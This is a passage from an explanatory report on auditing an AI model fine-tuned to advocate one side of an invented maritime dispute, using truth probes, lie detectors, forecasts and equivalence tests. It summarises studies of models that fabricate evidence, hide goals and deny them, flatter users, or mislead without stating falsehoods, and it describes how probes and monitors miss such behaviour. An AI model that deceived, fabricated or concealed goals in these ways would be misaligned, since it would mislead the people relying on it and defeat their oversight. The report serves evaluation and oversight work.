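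There is a possible mechanism for this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models can learn to separate true from false because true statements tend to appear together, and tracking which kind of text it is reading helps a model predict what comes next. They demonstrated this in a very small artificial model and found supporting evidence in real ones. A white paper that surrounds A's doubtful claims with accurate dates and treaty texts might therefore teach the model to group the claims with the facts, though nobody has tested this.

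The reef claim may not be easier to move than the claim about the aether, even though the model has read much less about it. In experiments that trained small Llama 3 models on false facts, the related claims that moved most had started close to certain rather than near 50%. This may be partly because claims at the extremes have more room to move back toward the middle.

The persona fine-tuning result of +0.05 is therefore best treated as the low end of the effect that advocacy fine-tuning might have. Character training may resemble advocacy fine-tuning more closely. It also lowered the retrained probe's scores for modern truths that the character's era had rejected, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. The ministry should look for a similar effect, because an advocate for A learns to dismiss B's evidence as well as to assert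 A's. If the ministry probed only A's claims, it could find no rise in their scores and miss a fall in the scores of B's claims.

### When true and false statements move closer together

Training on false material can also shrink the probe's scale by making truth less linearly separable. In Llama 3 8B, a probe's average score was 0.90 for plainly true statements and 0.02 for plainly false ones, a gap of 0.88. Training on documents that asserted one of three false facts, such as that cake batter needs frozen butter, cut the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Retraining the probe didn't restore the gap, so rotation of the truth direction wasn't the cause. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap at 0.88, but training on mathematical reasoning cut it to 0.75, so a change of subject can have a similar effect. The test used only 40 statements.

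*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result, in which probes separated honest from dishonest conditions better after five models had trained on wrong answers. Scores rose by 0.162 to 0.275 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That task differs from separating true statements from false ones, however, and the paper notes that the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself.

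Rescaling can hide a loss of separation, because it sets any remaining gap to 1. In the ministry's example, the raw gap shrinks from 5 to 4. A statement whose raw score had stayed at −1.5 would now score (−1.5 + 1)/4 = −0.125, down from 0.10. It would seem to have become less believable, although only the average score of the known falsehoods had changed. The ministry should therefore report how well the probe separates known true statements from known false ones in each of its four models. If the separation is much worse in the trained model than in the control, the lift is hard to interpret.

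### What else a probe might be tracking

Before setting out their four standards, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe can easily learn something other than truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes classified new scientific statements with 81 to 83% accuracy, but only 37 to 41% on negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60%.

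More varied training data can reduce this problem, as Marks and Tegmark found when they trained on statements and their opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann raise an objection that is harder to answer. Training a probe requires labels that are certainly right, so researchers can only use statements that nobody disputes. Those statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify and found in textbooks. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and do equally well on the test.

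For disputed claims, these properties may not coincide with truth. Advocacy fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of texts that assert A's case, so the model might come to represent a claim as often asserted without representing it as true. The probe's score could rise in either case.

Marks and Tegmark tested the simplest version of this worry, that probes only detect likely text. In negated sentences about cities, true statements tend to be less likely text than false ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some such datasets, while truth probes generalized well, so truth probes track more than the likelihood of the text. But Marks and Tegmark say they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

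The ministry's control model was trained on balanced material. If that material mentions A's claims as often as the speeches do, any lift in probe scores that remains after subtracting the control's lift is more likely to come from the endorsement than from the repetition.

Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that accurate information inside a model isn't necessarily the model's belief. They imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but these forecasts aren't what the uncle thinks. This is the reason for the standard that the model must use the information. One test is to push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the answers change, as they did for Marks and Tegmark. But when Ying and colleagues pushed along the most general truth direction, their model got slightly worse,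 although directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. The general direction may be easy to read without having much effect on what the model says.

### Probes under role-play

A probe might also track the view of whichever role the model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Three models answered factual questions both in these roles and as ordinary assistants, producing 8,916 responses. The researchers then checked whether eight existing probes scored the factual answers above the false ones.

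In the first version of the test, each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the role. The stricter version put both the true and the false answer under the role's prompt. Three further tests gave the false answer a property that the true answer usually has. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the conversation made the false answer more likely. In the role's-belief test, the prompt described someone who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it.

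The table gives the results on Llama 3.3 70B for a probe in the style of Marks and Tegmark, the same probe adapted to the chat format, and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| Test | Plain-text probe | Chat-format probe | New probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roles, each answer under its own prompt | 0.628 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
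| Roles, both answers under the role's prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Likelihood | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Role's belief | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

The failures on compliance are the most worrying for the ministry. Advocacy fine-tuning teaches the model that it is supposed to assert A's claims. A probe that scores compliant answers as true could then give those claims higher scores even if the model's view of the facts hadn't changed. The new probe avoids this because its training included questions the model was told to answer wrongly, with the answers labelled by whether they were factually correct. The ministry can build its own probe the same way.

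The new probe's results on the roles are better evidence than its success on the compliance test, because its training was designed with the compliance problem in mind but didn't include the roles. Other confounding factors probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 on the stricter role test.

These findings weaken some of Sturgeon and colleagues' results more than others. Their probes used plain-text statements like those behind the weakest column of the table. If such a probe leaned toward the role's view, it should have exaggerated the lift after persona fine-tuning, but that lift was only 0.05. Their conclusion that persona fine-tuning changes little inside the model is therefore fairly safe, while the larger lifts after character training and emergent misalignment are more open to question. The direction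 that separated what a character would endorse from what it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to Sturgeon and colleagues' truth direction, which supports their results. Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the statements in that study appeared in the user's turn, so the model hadn't made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's own turn didn't significantly change the results.

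All the roles in the stress test came from prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, but in the ministry's case, training may have changed that self. A probe that passes on the original model could fail on the trained one, so the ministry should run the stress tests on all four models.

### Slant that a truth probe can miss

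An assessment can mislead the minister without containing a false sentence. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and an answer that was misleading but not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt animals such as antelope and zebras. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary truth probe flagged 83.5% of the false answers but only 53.6% of the misleading ones. Training the probe on short dialogues raised the share of misleading answers it flagged to 74.2%. An advocate who lists every precedent that helps A and none that helps B would mislead in much the same way. The ministry can use a probe to score individual claims in the dispute, but an assessment could still be unfair even if every sentence in it scored high.

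Flattery is difficult to detect for a related reason. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model changed its answer to suit a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary facts could barely distinguish these answers from sincere ones, scoring about 0.55 where 0.5 is chance. Adding examples of flattery to the probes' training data fixed this, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to tell them apart.

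Truth probes are also unsuitable for the ministry's value questions, because nobody can label the answers true or false, and this leaves a gap in the evidence. Saha and colleagues found that preference training reorganized models' internal directions more for value-laden concepts (an average shift of 1.74 on their measure) than for factual ones (1.47).

### Closed models

Running a truth probe requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't normally provide. If the ministry trains its model through a company's service, only the company can run the probe. The ministry could send the company its statements and ask for the scores, but it would have to trust the company to choose the layer and the probe properly.

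Alternatively, the ministry could train an open model on the same material and probe that. The result would show whether the material can move a model's representation of the dispute, but not how far it has moved the closed model's, because models can respond differently to the same kind of training. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, emergent misalignment produced a lift of 0.28 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.15 in Qwen 3 8B, and character training produced lifts of 0.124 and 0.089 respectively. A ministry that wants internal evidence about the model its minister will use has to choose one with open weights before training starts.

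## Telling a changed belief from changed reporting

In this invented example, the ministry now has four results. Compared with the control, its trained model has drifted toward Country A by 0.70 log-odds on direct questions, by 0.25 log-odds in the role of a neutral analyst, and by 7 percentage points in its forecasts. The probe lift for A's claims is +0.04. A different prompt may recover the old assessment if the model still represents A's case as it did before and only describes it more favourably, but this is much less likely to work if the model has come to believe A's case.

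### What each explanation predicts

The answers could also have changed because the model has become indifferent to truth, has learned a reflex (a fixed link between certain prompts and certain sentences) or has lost general ability. For each explanation, the table shows how the model's results would differ from the control model's if that explanation alone were true.

| Explanation | Stated answers | Analyst-role answers | Indirect reasoning | Forecasts | Truth probe |
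| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed belief | Move toward A | Move about as much | Conclusions rest on A's claims | Tilt toward A | Lift for the claims concerned |
| Changed reporting | Move toward A, but strong claims still get more support than weak ones | Move less if the habit belongs to a role, as much if it doesn't | Little change where the prompt doesn't bring up the dispute | Tilt only if the habit extends to forecasts | Little or no lift |
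| Indifference to truth | Move toward A, with weak claims getting as much support as strong ones | Depend on what the question seems to want | Premises change to suit the conclusion | Tilt, with poorer resolution | Little lift, and answers no longer follow the scores |
| Learned reflex | Move on familiar wordings, little on new ones | Move only if the prompt contains the trigger | No change | No change unless the question contains the trigger | Little or no lift |
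| General damage | Get worse on every subject, with no consistent side | Same | Gets worse on every subject | Higher Brier score, tilt near zero | True and false statements move closer together on every subject |

Some pairs remain hard to separate even with all five measures. A changed belief looks like a thorough pretence in every column but the last. Slocum and colleagues' pretending models passed many of the behavioural tests, and an ordinary truth probe can also give the wrong result. Changed reporting looks like indifference unless the ministry tests claims of clearly different strength. A reflex triggered by any mention of the dispute is practically the same as indifference confined to the dispute. A reflex can also look like a shallow belief, which the model asserts when asked but doesn't reason from.

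General damage is easier to recognize because it affects subjects that have nothing to do with A or B. Wrong answers on the training subject don't prove damage. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers, it did about as well on a general knowledge test as copies trained on correct answers, apart from modest losses in some of the trivia runs. Damage is harder to recognize when it is confined to the dispute and the model can no longer tell A's good evidence from its bad evidence. An experiment with courtroom persuasion may have produced similar damage.

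### When a model stops recognizing its own inventions

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors. The cases were real trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, held between 1674 and 1913. The researchers used 1,121 cases for reinforcement learning and kept 100 for testing. In each case the prosecutor had a numbered list of the evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, which stated its probability of guilt after every turn. The reward was

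$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1f$$

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is its probability after the third turn, and f is a score for answering in the right format. The reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor kept to the evidence.

Training made both models more persuasive. They raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt, which started at 10%, by an average of 0.86 after training, up from 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. For example, at the trial of two men for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited invented surveillance video from a public house. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

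Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell that these claims were invented. For each model they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, at steps 0, 50 and 100. Every checkpoint then judged all three sets in two ways:

- Outside the role, the model saw the case background, the evidence and one claim, and had to say whether the claim was a true and accurate fact about the case.
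- Inside the role, it saw the trial up to the turn before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer for the record.

The error rate is the share of fabrications that the model accepted as true. On the same claims, later checkpoints made more errors than earlier ones, and errors were more common inside the role than outside it. But each checkpoint more easily spotted fabrications from later in training, perhaps because they had become as blatant as the video. When the final prosecutor judges its own latest fabrications, its greater tendency to err raises the error rate, while the fabrications' being easier to spot lowers it.

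The model's errors also increased outside the prosecutor role, which should not have happened if training had changed only how it reports in that role. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication is sometimes a failure to recognize invented claims rather than deliberate deception. The evidence list was in the prompt, so the model needed only to check the claim against it. Its failure to do so looks more like a lost ability, or a lost habit of checking, than a new view of the case, though it could be called a changed belief because the model now accepts something false.

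There is a third possibility, which is that training made the models readier to answer "true" to anything. The test included only fabricated claims, so it can't rule this out. It would also have needed genuine items of evidence. Let h be the share of genuine items that a model accepts and f the share of fabrications that it accepts. Then

$$\text{discrimination}=\text{log-odds}(h)-\text{log-odds}(f),\qquad \text{lean}=\frac{\text{log-odds}(h)+\text{log-odds}(f)}{2}$$

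Here are two ways in which the same error rate could come about, with invented numbers:

| | Accepts genuine evidence | Accepts fabrications | Discrimination | Lean toward "true" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 2.77 | 0 |
| After, if the model just says "true" more | 94% | 50% | 2.75 | 1.38 |
| After, if it has lost ability | 80% | 50% | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The error rate on fabrications rises from 20% to 50% in both cases, but in the middle row the model still distinguishes the two kinds of claim as well as it did before.

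Some of the labels may also be wrong. Wei and colleagues illustrate the test with a claim from a murder case during a ghost scare, that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd. But they had instructed the model extracting fabrications to leave out statements about what is absent, such as "no witness saw". By that rule the claim isn't a fabrication, and a checkpoint that called it true may have been right. People who checked the extracting model's overall verdicts on 30 games mostly agreed with them, but this doesn't show how many individual claims were mislabelled.

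In a further experiment, the models practiced recognizing fabrications, using both true and false items, while they trained as prosecutors. They became nearly perfect at it but used almost as many misaligned strategies, such as fabrication and coercion, as prosecutors without the practice. Penalizing those strategies cut their number by more than half without significantly improving recognition. So even if the ministry's model can identify an invented precedent when asked, it may still put one in a speech.

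*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar loss of recognition in agents optimized to deceive. Agents under neutral or honesty-focused optimization identified all their own false statements. Those optimized for deception identified 67% with Gemini and 70% with Qwen, and never labelled an honest statement as deceptive. These results don't establish that the agents had stopped recognizing some of their lies, because an agent that had only become more reluctant to admit deception would also leave some lies unreported and make no false confessions.

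*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines open models from Chinese developers, which often refuse questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or give false answers, but sometimes answer correctly. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored one. This looks like changed reporting, with the knowledge still intact. However, the researchers preferred questions that sometimes drew true answers, so their sample favours cases in which the knowledge had survived.

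The ministry can run its own version of the recognition test. It would mix precedents its model invented in speeches with genuine ones from the case file, then ask all four models which are genuine, both as A's counsel and without a role. It should give the models the file, so that the test measures how well they check precedents rather than how well they remember them, and it should report discrimination and lean separately.

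### When claims stop following beliefs

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech made without regard for its truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human approval leads models toward this indifference, because it rewards answers that satisfy people and doesn't separately reward true ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues tried to measure this indifference in *Machine Bullshit*.

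Their main test casts the model as a shopping assistant. A customer wants a particular feature, such as an OLED screen, but can see only the prices of three products, while the assistant also has a list of features. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios: the cheapest product had the feature, it lacked the feature, or the assistant had no information either way. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

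| Information given to the assistant | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the claims still followed the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues defined a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

For each statement, the belief p is the probability the model gives to the statement being true. In the formula, μ₁ is the average p for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average p for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p across all statements, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The correlation r is close to 1 if the claims follow the beliefs and close to −1 if the model systematically says the opposite of what it believes. The index is near 0 in both cases and near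 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated.

Take six claims about the maritime dispute, with invented beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is 0.31. If the model asserts every claim but the last, then μ₁ = 0.58, μ₀ = 0.10 and q = 5/6, so

$$r=\frac{0.58-0.10}{0.31}\sqrt{\frac56\times\frac16}\approx0.58,\qquad \text{BI}\approx0.42$$

Here is the index for that pattern and three others:

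| What the model asserts | r | Bullshit Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three claims it believes most | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| All but the claim with belief 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| All but the claim with belief 0.7 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| The three claims it believes least | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The model with an index of 0.42 has lowered the level of belief it requires before asserting a claim, but it still denies the claim it believes least. Its reporting has changed without it becoming indifferent to truth, and the index can't distinguish this change from moderate indifference. If the model asserted all six claims, as a heavily trained advocate easily could, there would be no μ₀ and the index would be undefined.

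After the training for satisfaction, the index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). The shopping results suggest that much of the change in behaviour came from the model becoming far readier to say yes, though it also became somewhat less sensitive to the truth. Before training, the odds that Llama 3 claimed the feature were 52 times as high when it was present as when it was absent, and afterwards they were still 21 times as high. Liang and colleagues describe a larger loss of sensitivity because their measure of association between truth and claim, Cramér's V, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Cramér's V also tends to fall when most of the answers are in one category.

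They conclude that the model becomes uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. After training, it asserted claims much more often at the same level of measured belief, especially when that belief was low. But they measured belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of the answer, which is also a stated answer under another framing. So they showed only that training changed what the model told customers more than it changed its multiple-choice answers. The prompt also contained the relevant information, or the fact that it was missing, whereas no prompt can give the minister's model the answer to who fished the reef first.

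The same measure would lead to a different diagnosis for the ministry. Its 0.70 comes from the probabilities of two listed answers, which is almost exactly how Liang and colleagues measure belief, so by their definition the ministry's model has changed its belief. If a model's multiple-choice answer stays the same while its other claims change, that is good evidence that it still has its old belief. If the multiple-choice answer changes too, the belief may have changed, or the new way of reporting may have spread to that format.

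### Checking that the model believes otherwise

If training has changed only the reporting, the model must still represent A's case as weaker than it claims it is. Cooney and colleagues apply the same requirement to lying, counting a statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise in the context where it makes the statement. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement a "knowing falsehood" if the model believes it is false, even if it is true. If the trained model says that A's fishermen came first while representing the opposite, its statement is a knowing falsehood even if archival evidence later proves A right.

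Most published models built to lie haven't been shown to meet this requirement. In three of the seven families that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour, and the developers of one family said their models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. The best evidence was for models trained to believe that the user has a certain gender and to deny knowing it. Even there, a model trained to treat the user as female assumed a male user in 23% of new situations.

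Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models and kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. To check whether the belief extended beyond the training examples, they gave the gender models tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb form can depend on the speaker's gender. Models based on Qwen 3.5 27B used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%.

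They then tested lie detectors on these models. The scores below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
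| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Some of the drop comes from badly placed cut-offs. The chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer does not depend on a cut-off, and it fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the probe on the statement and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the probe on "did you lie?". The ministry should therefore rely on comparisons with known statements in the same model rather than on a fixed score above which an answer counts as a lie.

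Newer probes do much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the probes ranked a lie above an honest denial 90.4 to 99.7% of the time. The figures were 81% and 83% for the two gender models and 63% for one trained to underperform in maths. The researchers argue that the maths model may not have believed it had the goal in that conversation. Its score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The models' own probabilities of answering yes or no to "Did you respond truthfully?" worked about as well, with a median score of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes.

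On political questions put to models from Chinese developers, the same kind of probe ranked a false answer above a truthful one at least 98% of the time, except in the smallest model. The researchers left out answers that their judge considered only partly false, which made the task easier. The ministry's case is also harder because nobody knows whether the reef claim is true. If a detector finds no conflict between the model's answer and its belief, the belief may have changed, or the detector may not work on contested claims.

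A model's beliefs can also depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. With the cut-off set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the character serving free users might be said to "believe" that it has no such goal. The ministry should take probe readings in each role, because a reading taken without a role may not apply to the analyst.

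When a reading falls after training, it is worth checking that the instrument still works. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes one such check on models trained to accept false facts. An internal reading of falsity averaged 0.006 for the fact a model had been trained on, but 0.324 for false facts implanted in other models. The instrument could still detect falsehoods in the trained model, so the near-zero reading was probably genuine. The models' behaviour was consistent with this. After two rebuttals, the trained models still held the false fact in 47 to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The ministry can run the same check using false claims about a dispute between two other countries.

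Behaviour on unrelated subjects might also help distinguish a changed belief from changed reporting. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models which stated a falsehood while still representing the true fact gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across 12 facts the correlation was 0.96, with one clear exception. Embedding the same falsehood in a coherent story, which made models more likely to believe it, produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12. If advocacy works in a similar way, a rise in general misbehaviour would be a sign of changed reporting. The absence of a rise would be only weak evidence of a changed belief, because the original model gives A's claims roughly even odds, so arguing for them doesn't contradict its beliefs much. The ministry could therefore get a better-behaved advocate by convincing the model of A's claims, but this would compromise the model's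 assessments.

### The diagnosis for the ministry's model

The four invented results fit changed reporting best, with the new habit extending to the forecasts. They don't exclude a change of belief.

General damage is unlikely to be the main cause, because all four results lean toward A and general damage wouldn't be expected to favor one side. The ministry can confirm this if its trained model does as well as the control on unrelated facts, such as wheat harvests. A narrow reflex is also unlikely, because the model's forecasts shifted too, and they concern future patrols, votes and rulings that the training material didn't describe.

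Indifference to truth is harder to rule out, because an average drift of 0.70 doesn't show how the drift is spread across claims. The ministry can plot the trained model's log-odds for each claim against the control's. If the points lie on a line with a slope near 1, shifted upward by about 0.70, the model still ranks A's claims as before but rates them all higher. A slope near 0 would mean that weak claims now get as much support as strong ones.

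Drift falls from 0.70 to 0.25 when the model answers in the analyst role, which is the best evidence for changed reporting. A change of belief alone would have left drift at 0.70, unless the role makes the model more cautious about everything.

That leaves a shift of 0.25 to explain. At even odds, the 7-point tilt in the forecasts is equivalent to 0.28 log-odds, so the forecasts and the analyst's answers have moved by about the same amount. Either a change in belief of about 0.25 or a mild habit of favouring A on any question about the dispute would produce this agreement.

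The probe might seem to decide the matter, since +0.04 is close to zero. But a small change of belief should produce only a small lift. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the control model gives plainly true statements a 98% chance of being true and plainly false ones 2%. The gap between them is 7.8 log-odds, and on the probe's scale it is 1. If probe scores rose in proportion to log-odds, the predicted lifts would be

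$$\frac{0.25}{7.8}\approx0.03\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.70}{7.8}\approx0.09$$

The 95% interval for the measured lift runs from −0.01 to +0.09, so it is consistent with no change of belief, a change of 0.25 or, at its edge, a change of the full 0.70. The proportionality assumption is crude, because the original model gave A's claims roughly even odds while the probe scored them at only 0.10. If the scale is compressed at the low end, a real change of belief would produce an even smaller lift. The ministry still has to subtract the control model's lift from the +0.04.

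The ministry has no result yet for indirect reasoning, so that is the most useful test to run next. It can ask the trained and control models to plan the archive research or estimate the catch landed in A's ports in 1900, without mentioning who fished the reef first. If only the trained model's answers rely on A having fished it first, a changed belief becomes the better explanation for the remaining 0.25. If the two models' answers look alike, the remainder is probably habit.

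More probing would help less, because the ministry would need five or six times as many statements to detect a lift of 0.03 reliably. Even then, the result would describe a single training run, and another run could give a different lift.

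## Deciding how much drift is acceptable

The ministry knows that its model's forecasts have moved 7 points toward Country A, and it has to decide whether that is too much. It doesn't seem to have a ready-made limit to apply. US intelligence standards and federal purchasing guidance don't give a numerical limit for this kind of drift. OpenAI and Anthropic publish measures of political bias, but use them to compare models, not to set a maximum. Other governments may have their own rules.

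### The nearest rules

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, governs the work of US intelligence analysts. The director last reapproved it in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Under the directive, assessments "must not be distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of any audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. Read literally, this allows no drift, but the directive doesn't specify how wrong an assessment may be. It also requires analysts who change a judgement to explain what new information or reasoning led them to do so. Drift from advocacy fine-tuning would be hard to justify under that rule, since the control model was given the same facts and its beliefs changed less.

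On the directive's scale of probability words, a chance of 45 to 55% is "roughly even" and one of 55 to 80% is "likely", so raising a true 50% by 7 points changes it from "roughly even" to "likely". If forecasts were spread evenly between 1 and 99%, a 7-point shift would change the word for about 40% of them, and a 3-point shift for about 18%.

The US budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A speech for A written on request would presumably be allowed under this rule. A territorial claim isn't obviously partisan or ideological, so the truthfulness principle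 fits the minister's assessments better. Agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and can ask resellers whether they have fine-tuned the model. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The closest thing to a rule about drift is a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government. The clause covers language models that process government data and took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors have seven days to tell the government about any material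 change that "materially increases" bias or makes the model's output less truthful. The government can also run its own tests and suspend the model at any time. Will gives no figure for what counts as material.

The companies' measures are more precise, but they don't measure drift in sincere beliefs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles. A model grades the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as covering one side more fully or presenting political opinions as its own. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity score above zero, so a limit of zero would fail them too.

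OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations aren't political. In the sample described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Nearly all of the minister's questions will be about the dispute, so the ministry needs to know how often the model's answers to those questions are biased.

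A pass mark for political even-handedness means little without the test and the grader it was set for. Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests from opposing sides and compares the replies, but it acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts, it sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one reply only observed that the issue was complex. Claude, the usual grader, marked such pairs down. The choice of test matters even more. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs but 38% on the paper's own test of whether a model uses the same rhetoric for both sides.

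### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the ministry tests another version of its model on just 20 forecasts and finds a shift of 3 points toward A. If the differences from the control have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +7.4 points. The measured shift isn't statistically significant, but the true shift could plausibly be 6 or 7 points. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, the ministry could pass almost any model by testing it on few enough forecasts.

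Official test reports often contain differences too small to establish a change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error. The test didn't establish a decline, but there may have been one.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The ministry assumes that the drift is too large until the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use the same method to decide whether a generic drug is absorbed like the original. The ministry first fixes an equivalence margin δ, the largest drift it will accept, and then requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside it:

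$$-\delta<d-1.645\,\text{SE}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d+1.645\,\text{SE}<\delta$$

Here d is the measured drift and SE is its standard error. Each inequality is a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the interval is 90% rather than 95%. A model whose true drift is exactly at the margin passes at most 5% of the time. The lower limit also catches overcorrection that has tilted the model toward B.

With a margin of 3 points on forecasts, the invented results are as follows:

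| Version | Shift toward A | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 7.0 | 6.0 to 8.0 | Yes | Fails |
| Retrained version | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Yes | Passes |
| Version tested on 20 forecasts | 3.0 | −0.7 to 6.7 | No | Undecided, so it can't be used yet |

The ministry can be confident that the retrained version has drifted, and equally confident that the drift is below 3 points. With a conventional significance test, it would have rejected this version and accepted the third.

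An equivalence test needs enough questions to make the interval narrow. To have an 80% chance of passing a model, the test needs about 95 independent questions if the model has no drift and about 275 if its true drift is 1.5 points. Related questions each add less information than independent ones. If the retrained version's 300 questions carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, its interval would run from −0.1 to 3.1 and it would narrowly fail.

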